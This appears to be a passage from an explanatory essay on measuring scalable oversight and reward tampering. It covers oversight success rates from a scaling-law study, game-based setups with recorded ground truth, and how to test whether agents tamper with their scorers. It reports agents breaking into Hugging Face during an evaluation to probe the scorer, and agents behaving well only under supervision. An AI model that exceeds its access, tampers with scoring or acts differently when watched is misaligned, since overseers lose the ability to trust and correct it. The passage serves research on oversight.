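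*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels and colleagues, 2025), a later study, suggests that such methods weaken as the gap grows. The study measured how models of different strengths perform in four games between an overseer and a stronger system. It then estimated how often oversight would succeed when the stronger system leads by 400 Elo points, enough for a chess player to win about ten games in eleven. The estimate was 52% for debate and between 9% and 14% for the other three games, one of which involved finding a flaw that the stronger system had hidden in a program. These figures are less precise than they look because they come from a mathematical model fitted to the games.

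Sandwiching needs people who know better than the model, so it stops working in any field where the model overtakes the experts. A game doesn't have this limit, because the program can record the true outcome. For example, people could judge a robot arm only through a badly placed camera while the log records whether the arm really pressed the button. The experimenter could then make the view worse step by step. This would imitate a weak overseer better than adding random errors to the labels, because the agent could learn what the camera misses.

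### Agents too weak to reach the scorer

An Atari agent can't find the wrapper that hides its score or rewrite the log, so the fact that it never tampers with them is no evidence that it would leave them alone if it could reach them. Christiano's argument about the reward button concerned a robot that could nag and frighten its user. An agent that can only move left, move right and fire can't test that argument.

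Some agents can now act well outside their task. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, judged in August that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, and less to steal the answers.

Researchers can put a scorer within a weak agent's reach, as *REALab* did with its blocks. If the agent tampers with it, the experiment has shown that training on that kind of feedback rewards tampering. If the agent doesn't tamper, it may just not have discovered how. A stronger agent might discover how but also recognise the test, and could then behave well only while being tested, just as Leike and colleagues' gridworld agents avoided the penalty tile only under supervision.

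Good behavior would be stronger evidence if researchers first showed that the agent could misbehave. They could openly reward one copy for changing its own score and confirm that it can. They could then train another copy on the feedback they want to test, giving it the same opportunity and no sign that anyone is watching.
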